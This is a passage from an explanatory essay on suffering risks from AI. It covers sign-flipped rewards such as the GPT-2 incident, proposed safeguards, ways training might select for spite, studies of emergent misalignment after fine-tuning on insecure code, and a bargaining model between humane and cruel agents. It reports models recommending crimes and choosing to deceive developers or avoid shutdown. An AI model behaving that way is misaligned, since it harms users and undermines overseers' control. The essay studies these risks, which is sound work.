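A formula in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the accompanying paper, makes it possible to work out an example. With the correct sign, the best possible model continues a passage $x$ with the text $y$ with probability

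$$\pi(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With the reward reversed, the exponent becomes $-r/\beta$. Suppose the original model writes something innocuous 99% of the time, something obscene 1% of the time, and gibberish once in a trillion times. The innocuous text is rated 0, the other two are rated −8, and $\beta$ is 1. With the correct sign, obscene text falls to about three in a million outputs. With the wrong sign, its weight grows by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000, and it makes up 97% of the output. Gibberish's weight grows by the same factor, but it was so rare to begin with that it still almost never appears.

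GPT-2 had no wish to hurt anyone, and a night of pornographic text did little harm. The incident matters because the result followed from the reversed objective, which favours whatever the original objective ranks lowest. That was explicit text in this case, but it could be a world full of torture for a powerful system with a detailed account of human values. OpenAI suggested a remedy modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the production line when they see a fault. A similar mechanism would have let any rater halt the training.

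### Keeping the worst outcomes out of reach

Yudkowsky's article on Arbital proposes a more basic precaution, which is to keep AI designs far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. Suppose developers wrote down $V$, a complete and correct statement of what humans value, and built a system to maximise it. Changing a single sign would make the system maximise $-V$ instead, and it would then seek out the worst world that humans can conceive of. The same change to a paperclip maximiser would merely make it get rid of paperclips. A blackmailer could also use a complete statement of human values to work out what to threaten.

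He does not ask developers to keep systems equally far from ordinary catastrophes, because he thinks that is impossible. Any system powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed, so developers can only try to prevent that failure, just as calculator makers ensure that 17 + 17 does not come out as −34. He thinks fates worse than death are a much narrower range of outcomes, so developers may be able to build useful systems that stay far from them.

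One apparent fix is to add a decoy term $W$ to the system's utility function $V$, giving $U = V + W$, where $W$ makes some pointless event the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of $U$, the system would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. A blackmailer would threaten to print them instead of threatening to cause suffering.

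However, a system able to modify itself would remove the decoy. Nobody would write that string by chance. It would appear only if the sign flipped or a blackmailer produced it, and in both cases only because $W$ is part of the utility function. A system that strongly disvalues those pieces of paper can therefore best prevent them by building a successor without $W$. That successor would have only $V$, so a sign flip would again give it $-V$.

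As a patch, Yudkowsky considers choosing an event that nobody cares about but that would happen now and then anyway. Deleting $W$ would no longer prevent the event, so the system would have a reason to keep $W$. But if $W$ had too much weight, the system would spend all its effort on preventing the event. The decoy also does not help if the error affects only part of the function. If $V$ alone changes sign, the system maximises $-V + W$, so it avoids the decoy event while still working towards the worst possible world.

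Another trick makes the objective's sign irrelevant. Suppose $U$ ranges from 0 to 1 and the system maximises $XU$, where $X$ is a switch it can easily set to 1 or −1. A correct system sets the switch to 1 and makes $U$ as large as possible. A system with the sign reversed minimises $XU$, so it sets the switch to −1 and also makes $U$ as large as possible. This protects against a flipped sign, but if an error replaced $U$ with $1 - U$, the system would still aim for the worst outcome.

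Yudkowsky's preferred remedy is to leave descriptions of fates worse than death out of the system. He has in mind an early, powerful system that carries out limited tasks for its operators and does not try to work out everything humans value. It would avoid all large effects on the world except those on an approved list. It would not torture anyone, because torture is not on the list, but it would contain no description of torture as the thing to avoid most. If the sign of its utility function were flipped, it might wreck the world, but nothing in it would single out suffering.

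A reader commenting on the article doubts that a system can learn what people value without learning as much about what they dislike. To find out whether someone values a cheeseburger or freedom from pain, one has to compare having it with not having it. This is a serious difficulty for any system that learns human values in full. Yudkowsky accepts that early systems should not aim at general value learning, but suggests that a system could learn from examples if the people labelling them gave death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. The system could then learn that people prefer cheeseburgers to hunger and life to death, without learning that they prefer death to torture.

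Giving death and torture the same label would make a system with a reversed utility function indifferent between killing everyone and torturing everyone. Killing is usually easier, so it would probably kill. But a system that works as intended would have the same indifference. Another commenter objects that such a system would not care if it had to choose between human extinction and something worse, and that it would refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. How much these objections matter depends on how often a system would face such choices.

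### Would anyone notice?

Many people think these precautions are unnecessary because a reversed system would behave so badly that its developers would notice. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the GPT-2 bug, includes one version of this reply, which is that a flipped sign leads to the worst outcome only if everything else is nearly perfect. The system needs a correct description of human values and the ability to act on it effectively, or it will use people as raw material. This argument is reassuring about present systems, but it implies that the danger grows as developers get better at specifying human values.

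The other version is that a system that starts out knowing nothing and trains on the reverse of its intended objective will probably fail to learn anything, or will misbehave while it is still too weak to resist correction. One participant put the chance that such a system would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million, and didn't go lower mainly out of caution about extremely small probabilities. The participant also assumed that OpenAI had switched its system off, but nobody at OpenAI noticed the problem until training was over. Others worried that a future system might learn faster than expected, or that its developers might be careless or in a hurry.

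The argument from timing also depends on how developers build the system. The participant who gave the estimate conceded that such a bug could occur if developers inserted a literal goal into a system that already knew a great deal about the world, but doubted that AI would develop that way. Current practice falls in between. Like GPT-2 in 2019, a modern language model learns most of what it knows before anyone trains it on a reward, so developers can no longer rely on catching the error while the system still knows little. But the reward changes the model's behaviour gradually, and a developer who looks at samples along the way will see something badly wrong. An error after deployment would be more dangerous, for instance if an engineer changed the meaning of a setting in a database from which a working system was still learning.

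Sign inversion is a real kind of error, but it would cause an s-risk only if several other failures also occurred. Tests for a reversed objective and alarms that stop training take little effort to add, and developers have reasons to want them that are unrelated to s-risks.

### Training that rewards harm

A flipped sign is easy to correct once someone finds it, but a goal that emerges during training is harder to find because nobody writes it down. Developers choose what to score, and training strengthens whatever tendencies raise the score. Nicolas Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk worry that spite, the wish to frustrate other agents' preferences, could be one of these tendencies, and describe four ways training might favour it.

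The simplest is competition. Suppose that four AI agents each gather 10 points in a game, and that each of them can also give up 1 point to destroy 2 points belonging to each of the other three. The final scores depend on how many agents use this option:

| Number of saboteurs | Score of each saboteur | Score of each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
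| 4 | 3 | none |

An agent always loses a point by sabotaging the others. If developers keep agents with high scores, regardless of what the others got, sabotage will die out. But if they keep the highest scorer in each game, sabotage will spread, because a saboteur always finishes one point ahead of an agent that leaves the others alone. Once all four are saboteurs, they get 3 points each instead of 10. If one stopped, its score would rise to 4, but it would come last because the others would have 5. Under this rule, lowering the other agents' scores increases an agent's chance of selection, $P(f_1 = \max_i f_i)$, as much as raising its own, so wanting the others to do badly is a direct proxy for what the developers reward.

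An agent that wins a contest by sabotaging its rivals may not be spiteful. It may only want to win, in which case it would leave them alone once the contest was over. Both kinds of agent behave identically during training, so developers can't use the scores to distinguish them. A spiteful winner may not be a sadist either, since nothing in the contest depended on what anyone felt.

Spite could also be useful because of how other agents react to it, which is how the vengeful herder in the earlier example kept his cow. AI agents that train together could select for the same trait, provided they can recognise it in one another. Macé and colleagues think this selection pressure would be strongest in games like chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. An agent that seems willing to crash wins more often, because its opponent's best response is to swerve.

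The third possibility is that a system learns to value suffering by imitating people. If it is trained to copy people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, it may come to value retaliation for its own sake. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain is the other side's loss, and a system could learn to do the same.

Some evidence suggests that language models have picked up human punitiveness and exaggerated it. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated participants run on four language models. Each participant watched someone divide 30 points with another player, and could then wipe out the divider's earnings at a cost of 0 to 9 of their own 10 points. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People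 punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the cost rose. The models reacted almost as strongly to a split of 16 to 14 as to one of 20 to 10, and the cost affected their decisions less.

These results are weaker evidence of vengefulness than they look. A language model has no use for points, so it loses nothing by spending them. A system that had only learned that unfairness deserves punishment would also behave the same way. The models are also old. The two reasoning models in the study, which work through a problem before answering, gave more weight to how many points punishment required than the other two did.

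The last mechanism is faulty generalisation, in which a tendency that works well in training leads to worse behaviour outside it. For example, agents might learn to cooperate by threatening to punish any betrayal forever, a policy known as grim trigger. If the threat works, no agent betrays another or carries out the punishment during training, so training doesn't correct the punishment's severity. The first betrayal after deployment could then bring a punishment far out of proportion to the offence. A system may also learn a simple wish to hurt betrayers more easily than it learns to calculate which punishments will deter them.

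Each mechanism suggests a change to training. Developers can select agents by their absolute scores, as in the example, or give each agent some reward for helping the others. They can replace contests where one side gains only at the other's expense with tasks that teach the same skills, although some safety methods rely on such contests, such as debates between two AI systems. They can leave out games like chicken and remove needless retaliation from the human examples that a system imitates. Because rare situations may never come up in ordinary training, they can also search for inputs that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it. All of this requires a way to distinguish spite from useful punishment, and nobody has a good test for that yet.

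Making a system less spiteful could backfire. If competitors think an AI system that shares human values will not retaliate, they may offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because competitors may not know how spiteful the system is or may have committed to a strategy before finding out. They also expect reducing spite to matter mostly when efforts to give a system good goals have failed, in which case humanity loses little if the system is easier to exploit. On balance, they consider reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm.

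A more basic doubt is whether developers who have failed to give a system good goals could still make its bad goals less spiteful. If goals depend heavily on what happens early in training, this works only if the early tendencies last in a form that people can predict. If goals depend little on the path training takes, the scoring rule has to shape the final goal, not just the system's behavior during training. Macé and colleagues are not confident that either condition holds. They still argue for further work because nothing known about AI rules out success and because some of the changes, such as selecting agents by absolute score, have little downside even if spite would never have arisen.

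### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found broadly harmful behaviour in language models that nobody had rewarded for it. They took models that had already gone through safety training and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. Afterwards the models praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

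How often models give misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise when the researchers fine-tuned models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough, and its apparent purpose seems to matter.

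A popular explanation is that the model takes on a different character. A language model initially trained on internet text learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Safety training then teaches it to write as a helpful assistant. If further training teaches it to give users dangerous code without a good reason, the simplest adjustment may be to write as a malicious character, who would behave badly on every subject.

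Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such characters inside four openly available models. They found patterns of internal activity that become stronger after harmful fine-tuning and are associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, among other things. Strengthening single patterns in a normal model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back to nearly normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and the deliberate use of power to harm.

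Nadaf tested whether the character exists before the harmful fine-tuning begins. He or she ran the same text through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless the first time and carefully cautious the second. Since the text was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from how the model represented the speaker. These differences lay along a few directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Harmful fine-tuning without any intervention made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to a model with no harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

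These are large effects, but they come from a single model. The removal also stopped the model from giving the kind of bad answers that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have prevented the model from playing any bad character at all. The model's behaviour also did not show the contrast that defined the experiment. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% were misaligned after training on the same code presented as educational.

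### Is there really an evil character?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the character-based explanation. They argue that the models are only extending what they learned to similar questions. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how close several hundred questions were to the harmful training examples. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less harm.

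The researchers also rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Such changes in format reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. They found no internal direction that represented misalignment in general. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the direction extracted from that model reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction extracted from a model fine-tuned on insecure code increased them to 15.28%.

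Their most direct test compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to act evil. If fine-tuning just switched on an evil character, the two should behave alike. The correlation between distance and harm averaged about −0.75 in four fine-tuned models, but only −0.08 in the instructed models. The instructed models varied widely, however. The correlation was +0.69 in one and −0.66 in another, so an evil character can produce the same pattern as fine-tuning in at least one model.

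The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nadaf found that three separately fine-tuned models changed in nearly the same direction, but all three had trained on bad advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Li and colleagues also found very similar directions in models trained on medical and financial advice, but almost no similarity between models trained on medical advice and models trained on insecure code. A model can contain representations of reckless characters that harmful training draws on, while the training examples determine how strongly it does so and on which questions. The evidence counts against the idea that a single evil personality takes over regardless of the training examples.

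If such a personality existed, it should at least describe itself consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned the same model on six harmful subjects and asked each version whether it was more like a well-behaved AI system or a harmful one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the harmful description in at least 96% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved one. Yet when the researchers took the most harmful of ten replies to each question, the version trained on bad security advice gave harmful replies to 97% of the questions and the one trained on bad legal advice to 92%, about as many as the versions that chose the harmful description.

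Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suspect that harmful fine-tuning partly breaks a model's ability to play any character. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people, asking each character every question ten times. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale was 19% before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four models, the researchers' measure of consistency between repeated answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. Most of the loss therefore comes from fine-tuning in general, and only the remainder is evidence that harmful training weakens a model's ability to play characters.

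### Malice in ordinary models

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that language models mention malice much less often than people do when explaining someone's behaviour, although models might be expected to learn malice in roughly human proportions if they learn their characters from human writing. In one study, people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. He either reports it or keeps quiet, and the participants wrote down why they thought he did so. Depending on what Stephan did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, mentioned such a wish in no more than 1% of its answers.

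Politeness does not seem to explain this. In a similar story about a doctor who reports fraud, Wu and Shi compared the model's ratings of his motives with measurements of its internal activity, and found no sign that it represented more malice than its ratings showed. The model was also able to suggest hostile motives, and did so in 55% to 93% of its answers when the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues.

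The study examines how models explain people's actions, not the models' own goals. But it suggests that a safety-trained language model is not full of human malice by default, although it can readily produce malice when the context calls for it. The villain stories that Vetter and colleagues traced would be consistent with this, since they provide such contexts.

### Harmful output is not a wish for suffering

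These experiments show that fine-tuned models produce harmful text, sometimes very often, but not that any AI system has a stable preference for suffering. In most of them, another language model scores each answer, and dangerous medical advice counts as misaligned whether it reflects cruelty, recklessness or imitation of bad advice in the training examples. Even the character that Nadaf isolated was reckless rather than sadistic. An agent that was merely indifferent to suffering, like the prison governor who saved on fuel, could give the same answers.

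To test whether a model values suffering, researchers would have to offer it choices between outcomes that differ only in how much someone suffers. A model that valued suffering would choose the one with more suffering however the question was worded, would give up other goals to get it, and would do so when carrying out tasks as well as in conversation. The instability that Weckauff and colleagues and Costa and Vicente report makes it doubtful that current misaligned models would meet these criteria, but none of these studies ran such a test, so the possibility remains open. A system that only imitated a cruel character could also cause terrible harm while the imitation lasted, if it had enough power.

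Remedies for emergent misalignment work better before or during training than afterwards. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the harmful tendency out of a fine-tuned model, but none removed it. After one of the edits, adding the harmful directions back made the model misaligned again as easily as before. Intervening during training can also go wrong. Nadaf reports a 2026 result from Drake and Eberstadt, who pushed a model away from the harmful character while training it on bad examples. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. They think the training process compensated for the push.

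In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied initial training, where a model first learns what AI systems are like. They trained several versions of a fairly small model from scratch and gave each one thousands of choices between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The version trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. After safety training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with the added documents still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary data.

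The questions were about deception and the pursuit of power, so nobody knows yet whether the same method would make cruelty less likely. It is also unclear whether developers should keep stories of misbehaving AI out of the training data. Tice and colleagues also trained a version on extra documents about such systems. Before safety training, this version chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary version. After safety training, it did so less often than the ordinary version, possibly because safety training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly.

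## What happens when one agent wants what another most wants to prevent?

Nobody has shown that any AI system has a stable desire for suffering. But suppose an agent with that desire came to power and had to share the universe with an agent that wanted lives to go well. Both could lose by fighting, because fighting wastes resources, so they might have reason to negotiate even though each would use its share for what the other most wants to prevent. Whether they could reach a deal depends on how strongly each objects to what the other wants.

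### Why enemies usually have something to negotiate about

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states ever go to war. War costs both sides something, he points out, so both would be better off if they agreed on its result in advance instead of fighting. In his simplest example, two players have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $0.5 \times 100 - 20 = 30$ dollars to each player on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

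The same reasoning works for any odds. Suppose that states A and B both want a territory, that A would win a war with probability $p$, and that the war would cost them $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured as fractions of what the whole territory is worth to each. If neither minds risk, A would rather accept any share above $p - c_A$ than fight, and B would rather give A any share below $p + c_B$ than fight. The settlements between these limits form the bargaining range, which has width $c_A + c_B$.

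Fearon argues that wars still happen partly because each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. If both players in the example were certain of winning, each would expect $80 from a war and no split could satisfy them both. Another reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal, for instance because it will be stronger later and could then demand more. A third possibility is that the prize, like a throne, can't be divided, but Fearon finds this less convincing because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, or draw lots.

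His argument also assumes both costs are positive, and he makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. This exception hardly matters among states, but it matters much more here because an agent that dreads suffering may welcome the destruction of resources that would have been used to cause it.

### A model with two agents

The following model is a simplified one, constructed for illustration. A humane agent with a flourishing objective and a cruel agent with a suffering-valuing utility function divide resources of total size 1. A share $f$ goes to flourishing, a share $s$ goes to suffering, and the rest stays unused. Their utilities are

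$$U_H = f - ks, \qquad U_C = s - mf,$$

where $k$ and $m$ are zero or positive. Both agents give an empty universe, with nothing in use, a utility of 0. The number $k$ is how many units of flourishing the humane agent would give up to prevent one unit of suffering. Similarly, $m$ is how many units of suffering the cruel agent would give up to prevent one unit of flourishing. Each number describes a trade-off within one agent's own preferences, so the model doesn't require any comparison between the two agents' utilities.

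If they fight, the humane agent wins with probability $p$, the war destroys a share $c$ of the resources, and the winner uses the rest. On average, a war therefore produces $(1-c)p$ of flourishing and $(1-c)(1-p)$ of suffering. Because the utilities are linear, each agent values the gamble the same as getting these averages for certain.

A deal that uses everything saves the share $c$ that the war would have destroyed, so what the agents are really negotiating about is how to use those savings. Suppose the deal adds $d$ to the average amount of suffering in a war and $c - d$ to the average amount of flourishing. The humane agent gains if the extra flourishing outweighs the extra suffering, and the cruel agent gains if the reverse is true by its own standards:

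$$c - d > kd, \qquad d > m(c - d).$$

Solving each inequality for $d$ and adding the average suffering in a war gives the bargaining range for $s$:

$$(1-c)(1-p) + \frac{cm}{1+m} \;<\; s \;<\; (1-c)(1-p) + \frac{c}{1+k}.$$

The lower limit is the least suffering the cruel agent will accept, and the upper limit is the most the humane agent will accept. Subtracting one from the other gives the width of the range:

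$$\frac{c(1-mk)}{(1+k)(1+m)}.$$

A weaker agent has to accept worse deals, but the range of deals it can choose from is just as wide, because the width doesn't depend on the odds of winning.

Take $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, so that the agents are equally strong and a war destroys a fifth of everything. Suppose first that the rival wants only paperclips and isn't cruel, so $s$ is the share it turns into paperclips. If neither agent minds what the other does, $k$ and $m$ are both 0. War would give each of them 0.4 on average, and they can divide the remaining 0.2 however they like, so the rival's share can be anything between 0.4 and 0.6. This is the situation Fearon describes.

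### A deal that is worse than an empty universe

Now suppose that the rival wants suffering but doesn't mind flourishing ($m = 0$), and that the humane agent considers a unit of suffering ten times as bad as a unit of flourishing is good ($k = 10$). The range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.4–0.418. The rival still wants at least the 0.4 it would get on average from a war, but the humane agent will let only a small part of the savings go to suffering, because each unit of suffering cancels ten units of flourishing.

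A deal with $s = 0.41$ and $f = 0.59$ is worth $0.59 - 4.1 = -3.51$ to the humane agent, while war is worth $0.8 \times (0.5 - 5) = -3.6$, so it should take the deal. But it would much prefer an empty universe, which is worth 0, to this or any other deal in the range. A deal that uses all the resources is better than an empty universe only if less than one eleventh of them, or about 9%, go to suffering. The humane agent would need about an 89% chance of winning a war before the cruel agent would accept so little.

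Any deal in the range also contains more suffering than a war would on average. The humane agent accepts the extra suffering because it gets much more flourishing in return. As $k$ grows, the upper limit falls towards 0.4 and the range disappears. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering would have no reason to prefer any of these deals to war.

In this example, the humane agent benefits from war's destructiveness. It values war at −3.6, but would value a coin toss for all the resources, with nothing destroyed, at −4.5. Half of what the war destroys would otherwise have been used for suffering, and the humane agent is willing to lose some flourishing to prevent that. In Fearon's terms, its cost of war is negative. A small bargaining range remains only because the cruel agent's cost is slightly larger than the humane agent's gain, when both are measured as shares of the resources.

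With a range this narrow, a small disagreement about the odds can prevent a deal. Suppose the humane agent believes the odds are even. If the cruel agent puts its own chance of winning above about 52.3%, the lowest share it will accept exceeds the highest share the humane agent will allow. With the paperclip maker, the two estimates would have to differ by 25 percentage points to rule out a deal. The narrow range also makes bluffing more dangerous. The cruel agent can ask for more if it seems to hate flourishing, and the humane agent can concede less if it seems to find suffering worse than it really does. If both exaggerate and are believed, they may conclude that no deal is possible when there is one.

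### Exact opposition

So far we have assumed that the cruel agent doesn't mind flourishing. If it does, it will also object to how the savings are used. The humane agent insists that flourishing get more than $k$ times as much of the savings as suffering, while the cruel agent insists that flourishing get less than $1/m$ times as much. Both demands can be met only if $k < 1/m$, or equivalently $mk < 1$.

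At $mk = 1$ the range closes to a point. With $k = 10$ and $m = 0.1$, both limits are about 0.418, and both agents are indifferent between that settlement and war. No other arrangement helps, because

$$U_C = s - 0.1f = -0.1(f - 10s) = -0.1\,U_H.$$

Two agents are exactly opposed if, for example, anything that changes one agent's utility by 1 changes the other's by 0.1 in the opposite direction. No deal can then help both, even one that uses a lottery or leaves resources unused.

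Game theorists call such a conflict strictly competitive. In a strictly competitive game, no outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other, even if the players can randomise. Textbooks had long claimed that every two-player game of this kind is a zero-sum game, in which one player's utility is always the negative of the other's, with the utilities on different scales. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, found no proof of this in the literature and supplied two for games with finitely many moves. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, proved a more general version. If two players' preferences are exactly reversed, including their preferences between gambles, then

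$$u_2 = -a u_1 + b, \quad a > 0.$$

The two agents in the example fit this formula with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$.

The condition about gambles is essential. Suppose one agent values three possible outcomes at 10, 6 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 6 and 10. They rank the outcomes in opposite orders, but both prefer the middle one for certain to a coin toss between the other two, because the toss is worth only 5 to each. The agents in the model also disagree about every choice between two divisions that use everything, whatever $k$ and $m$ are, because the humane agent always wants less suffering and the cruel agent always wants more. They can therefore look exactly opposed even when both would gain by avoiding a war.

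The everyday use of "zero-sum" invites the same mistake. According to the forum essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, the phrase suggests a transfer of resources, such as a theft, but in game theory it refers to utilities. The humane agent and the paperclip maker compete for a fixed stock of resources, but their conflict is not zero-sum because both prefer a peaceful division to a destructive war. By the essay's test, two agents are completely opposed if all possible outcomes, plotted with one agent's utility on each axis, lie on a single downward-sloping line. In the model, the outcomes fill a triangle whose corners are an empty universe, one full of flourishing and one full of suffering. The triangle collapses into a line at $mk = 1$.

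Agents that are close to exactly opposed have almost nothing to gain from a deal, so the problem matters even if the precise balance needed for exact opposition is unlikely. With $k = 10$ and $m = 0.099$, the range is less than 0.02% of the resources wide, and negotiating could easily use up more than that.

Some agents would also be exact opposites by construction. A system with a flipped sign, which maximises $-V$ instead of $V$, is the exact opposite of anyone who wants to maximise $V$. An agent that cares only about causing suffering is likewise the exact opposite of one that cares only about preventing it. But it is not the exact opposite of someone who also values happy lives, because more happiness with the same amount of suffering would be better for that person and no worse for the agent.

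### Peace by leaving everything unused

If $mk$ is greater than 1, no division that uses all the resources is better than war for both agents. With $k = m = 10$, the humane agent accepts no more than a 0.418 share of the resources going to suffering, while the cruel agent demands at least 0.582. But both would gain if they used less. Each agent dislikes the other's project ten times as much as it likes its own, so an equal split gives each $0.5 - 5 = -4.5$. If they leave all the resources unused, each gets 0.

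War gives each of them a payoff of −3.6. This is better than a peaceful equal split, because war destroys a fifth of the resources, but worse than mutual disuse, which removes everything they object to. They could also agree to take equal shares and leave some of the resources unused. Both would prefer this to war if more than a fifth stayed unused, and both would gain more as they used less.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) describes a mild, everyday version of such a deal. He has heard of couples who both stay home on election day because their votes would cancel out. They lose nothing, since the result is the same and they save themselves a trip. The humane agent in the model, however, gives up every good life it could have created. A compromise can therefore be better for both sides than the alternatives and still leave no flourishing.

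Leaving all the resources unused is the best symmetrical deal, but a stronger agent could demand more. If the humane agent had a 90% chance of winning, war would be worth −7.12 to the cruel agent, which would then prefer a deal that used up to 71% of the resources for flourishing and none for suffering. Even agents of equal strength would both prefer some lopsided deals to war, with up to 36% of the resources used for one side's purpose and none for the other's. When $mk$ exceeds 1, no efficient deal includes both flourishing and suffering, because both agents would gain by reducing the two in the right proportion until either flourishing or suffering was eliminated.

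Oddly, the humane agent does better against this rival, where it gets 0, than against the one that had no objection to flourishing, where it could get no more than about −3.4. It can offer a rival that hates flourishing not to create any, but that offer is worth nothing to a rival that doesn't care.

The difficulty is making the deal last. Suppose each agent controls half the resources and decides separately whether to use them. The table lists the humane agent's utility first.

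| | Cruel agent leaves its half unused | Cruel agent uses its half |
|---|---|---|
| **Humane agent leaves its half unused** | 0, 0 | −5, 0.5 |
| **Humane agent uses its half** | 0.5, −5 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Each agent gains 0.5 by using its own half, whatever the other does, but if both do so, each ends up with −4.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the choice that is better for each player separately leads to a worse result for both. It is also an instance of Fearon's commitment problem, because a promise not to use half the universe would have to hold for as long as anything usable remained in it. Destroying the resources would be more reliable than promising not to use them, and the agents could do it in small, matched steps so that neither risked much at a time by trusting the other.

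### How spite makes war cheaper

A hatred of flourishing threatens the deals in which both agents use resources. Raising $m$ raises the minimum amount of suffering the cruel agent will accept. The table shows the limits when the agents are equally strong and war destroys a fifth of everything.

| $k$ | $m$ | Least $s$ the cruel agent accepts | Most $s$ the humane agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
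| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.418 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.418 | 0.418 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.582 | 0.418 |

War normally makes the cruel agent worse off by destroying resources that could have gone to suffering. But it also destroys resources that could have gone to flourishing, and the more the agent hates flourishing, the more this offsets the loss. At even odds and with $m = 1$, the two effects cancel out. With $m = 2$, the agent benefits from the destruction. A coin toss for all the resources would be worth −0.5 to it, while a war at the same odds would be worth −0.4.

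Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk describe this effect in general terms. They add a second effect, that a spiteful agent finds victory more rewarding because its opponent ends up with less. In the model, the second effect does not change the range. A larger share in a peaceful deal also leaves less for the opponent, so spite raises the value of winning and of a good settlement by the same factor. The second effect would matter if war did some further harm that spite did not affect, such as the risk of damage to the agent itself. If this harm were 0.1 in utility, it would lower the smallest share the cruel agent accepts by 0.1 when $m$ is 0, but only by 0.05 when $m$ is 1, because each unit of the disputed resources is then worth twice as much to it.

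People in laboratories also pay to make others worse off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, notes that players often reject ungenerous offers, including many that would leave them with 30% or more of the money. He models this with the same kind of utility function as in the two-agent model, with a spiteful player giving the other's payoff a negative weight. Refusing a $3 offer costs the responder $3 and the proposer $7, so it is worth it to the responder if she values each dollar the proposer loses at more than about 43 cents.

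Levine assumes that nobody cares more about another player's payoff than about their own, whether out of altruism or spite. If that were true of the humane and cruel agents, $k$ and $m$ would both be below 1, so their product would be too, and there would always be a deal that used everything. The assumption is reasonable for strangers dividing $10. It is less reasonable for suffering, where the right size of $k$ is partly a moral question and many people would give up far more than one unit of happiness to prevent one unit of agony.

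Hatred of flourishing isn't quite the same as spite in the strict sense, which is directed at what the other agent wants. Suppose that the cruel agent likes suffering for its own sake and also gives the humane agent's utility a negative weight $h$. Its utility function is then

$$s - h(f - ks) = (1 + hk)s - hf.$$

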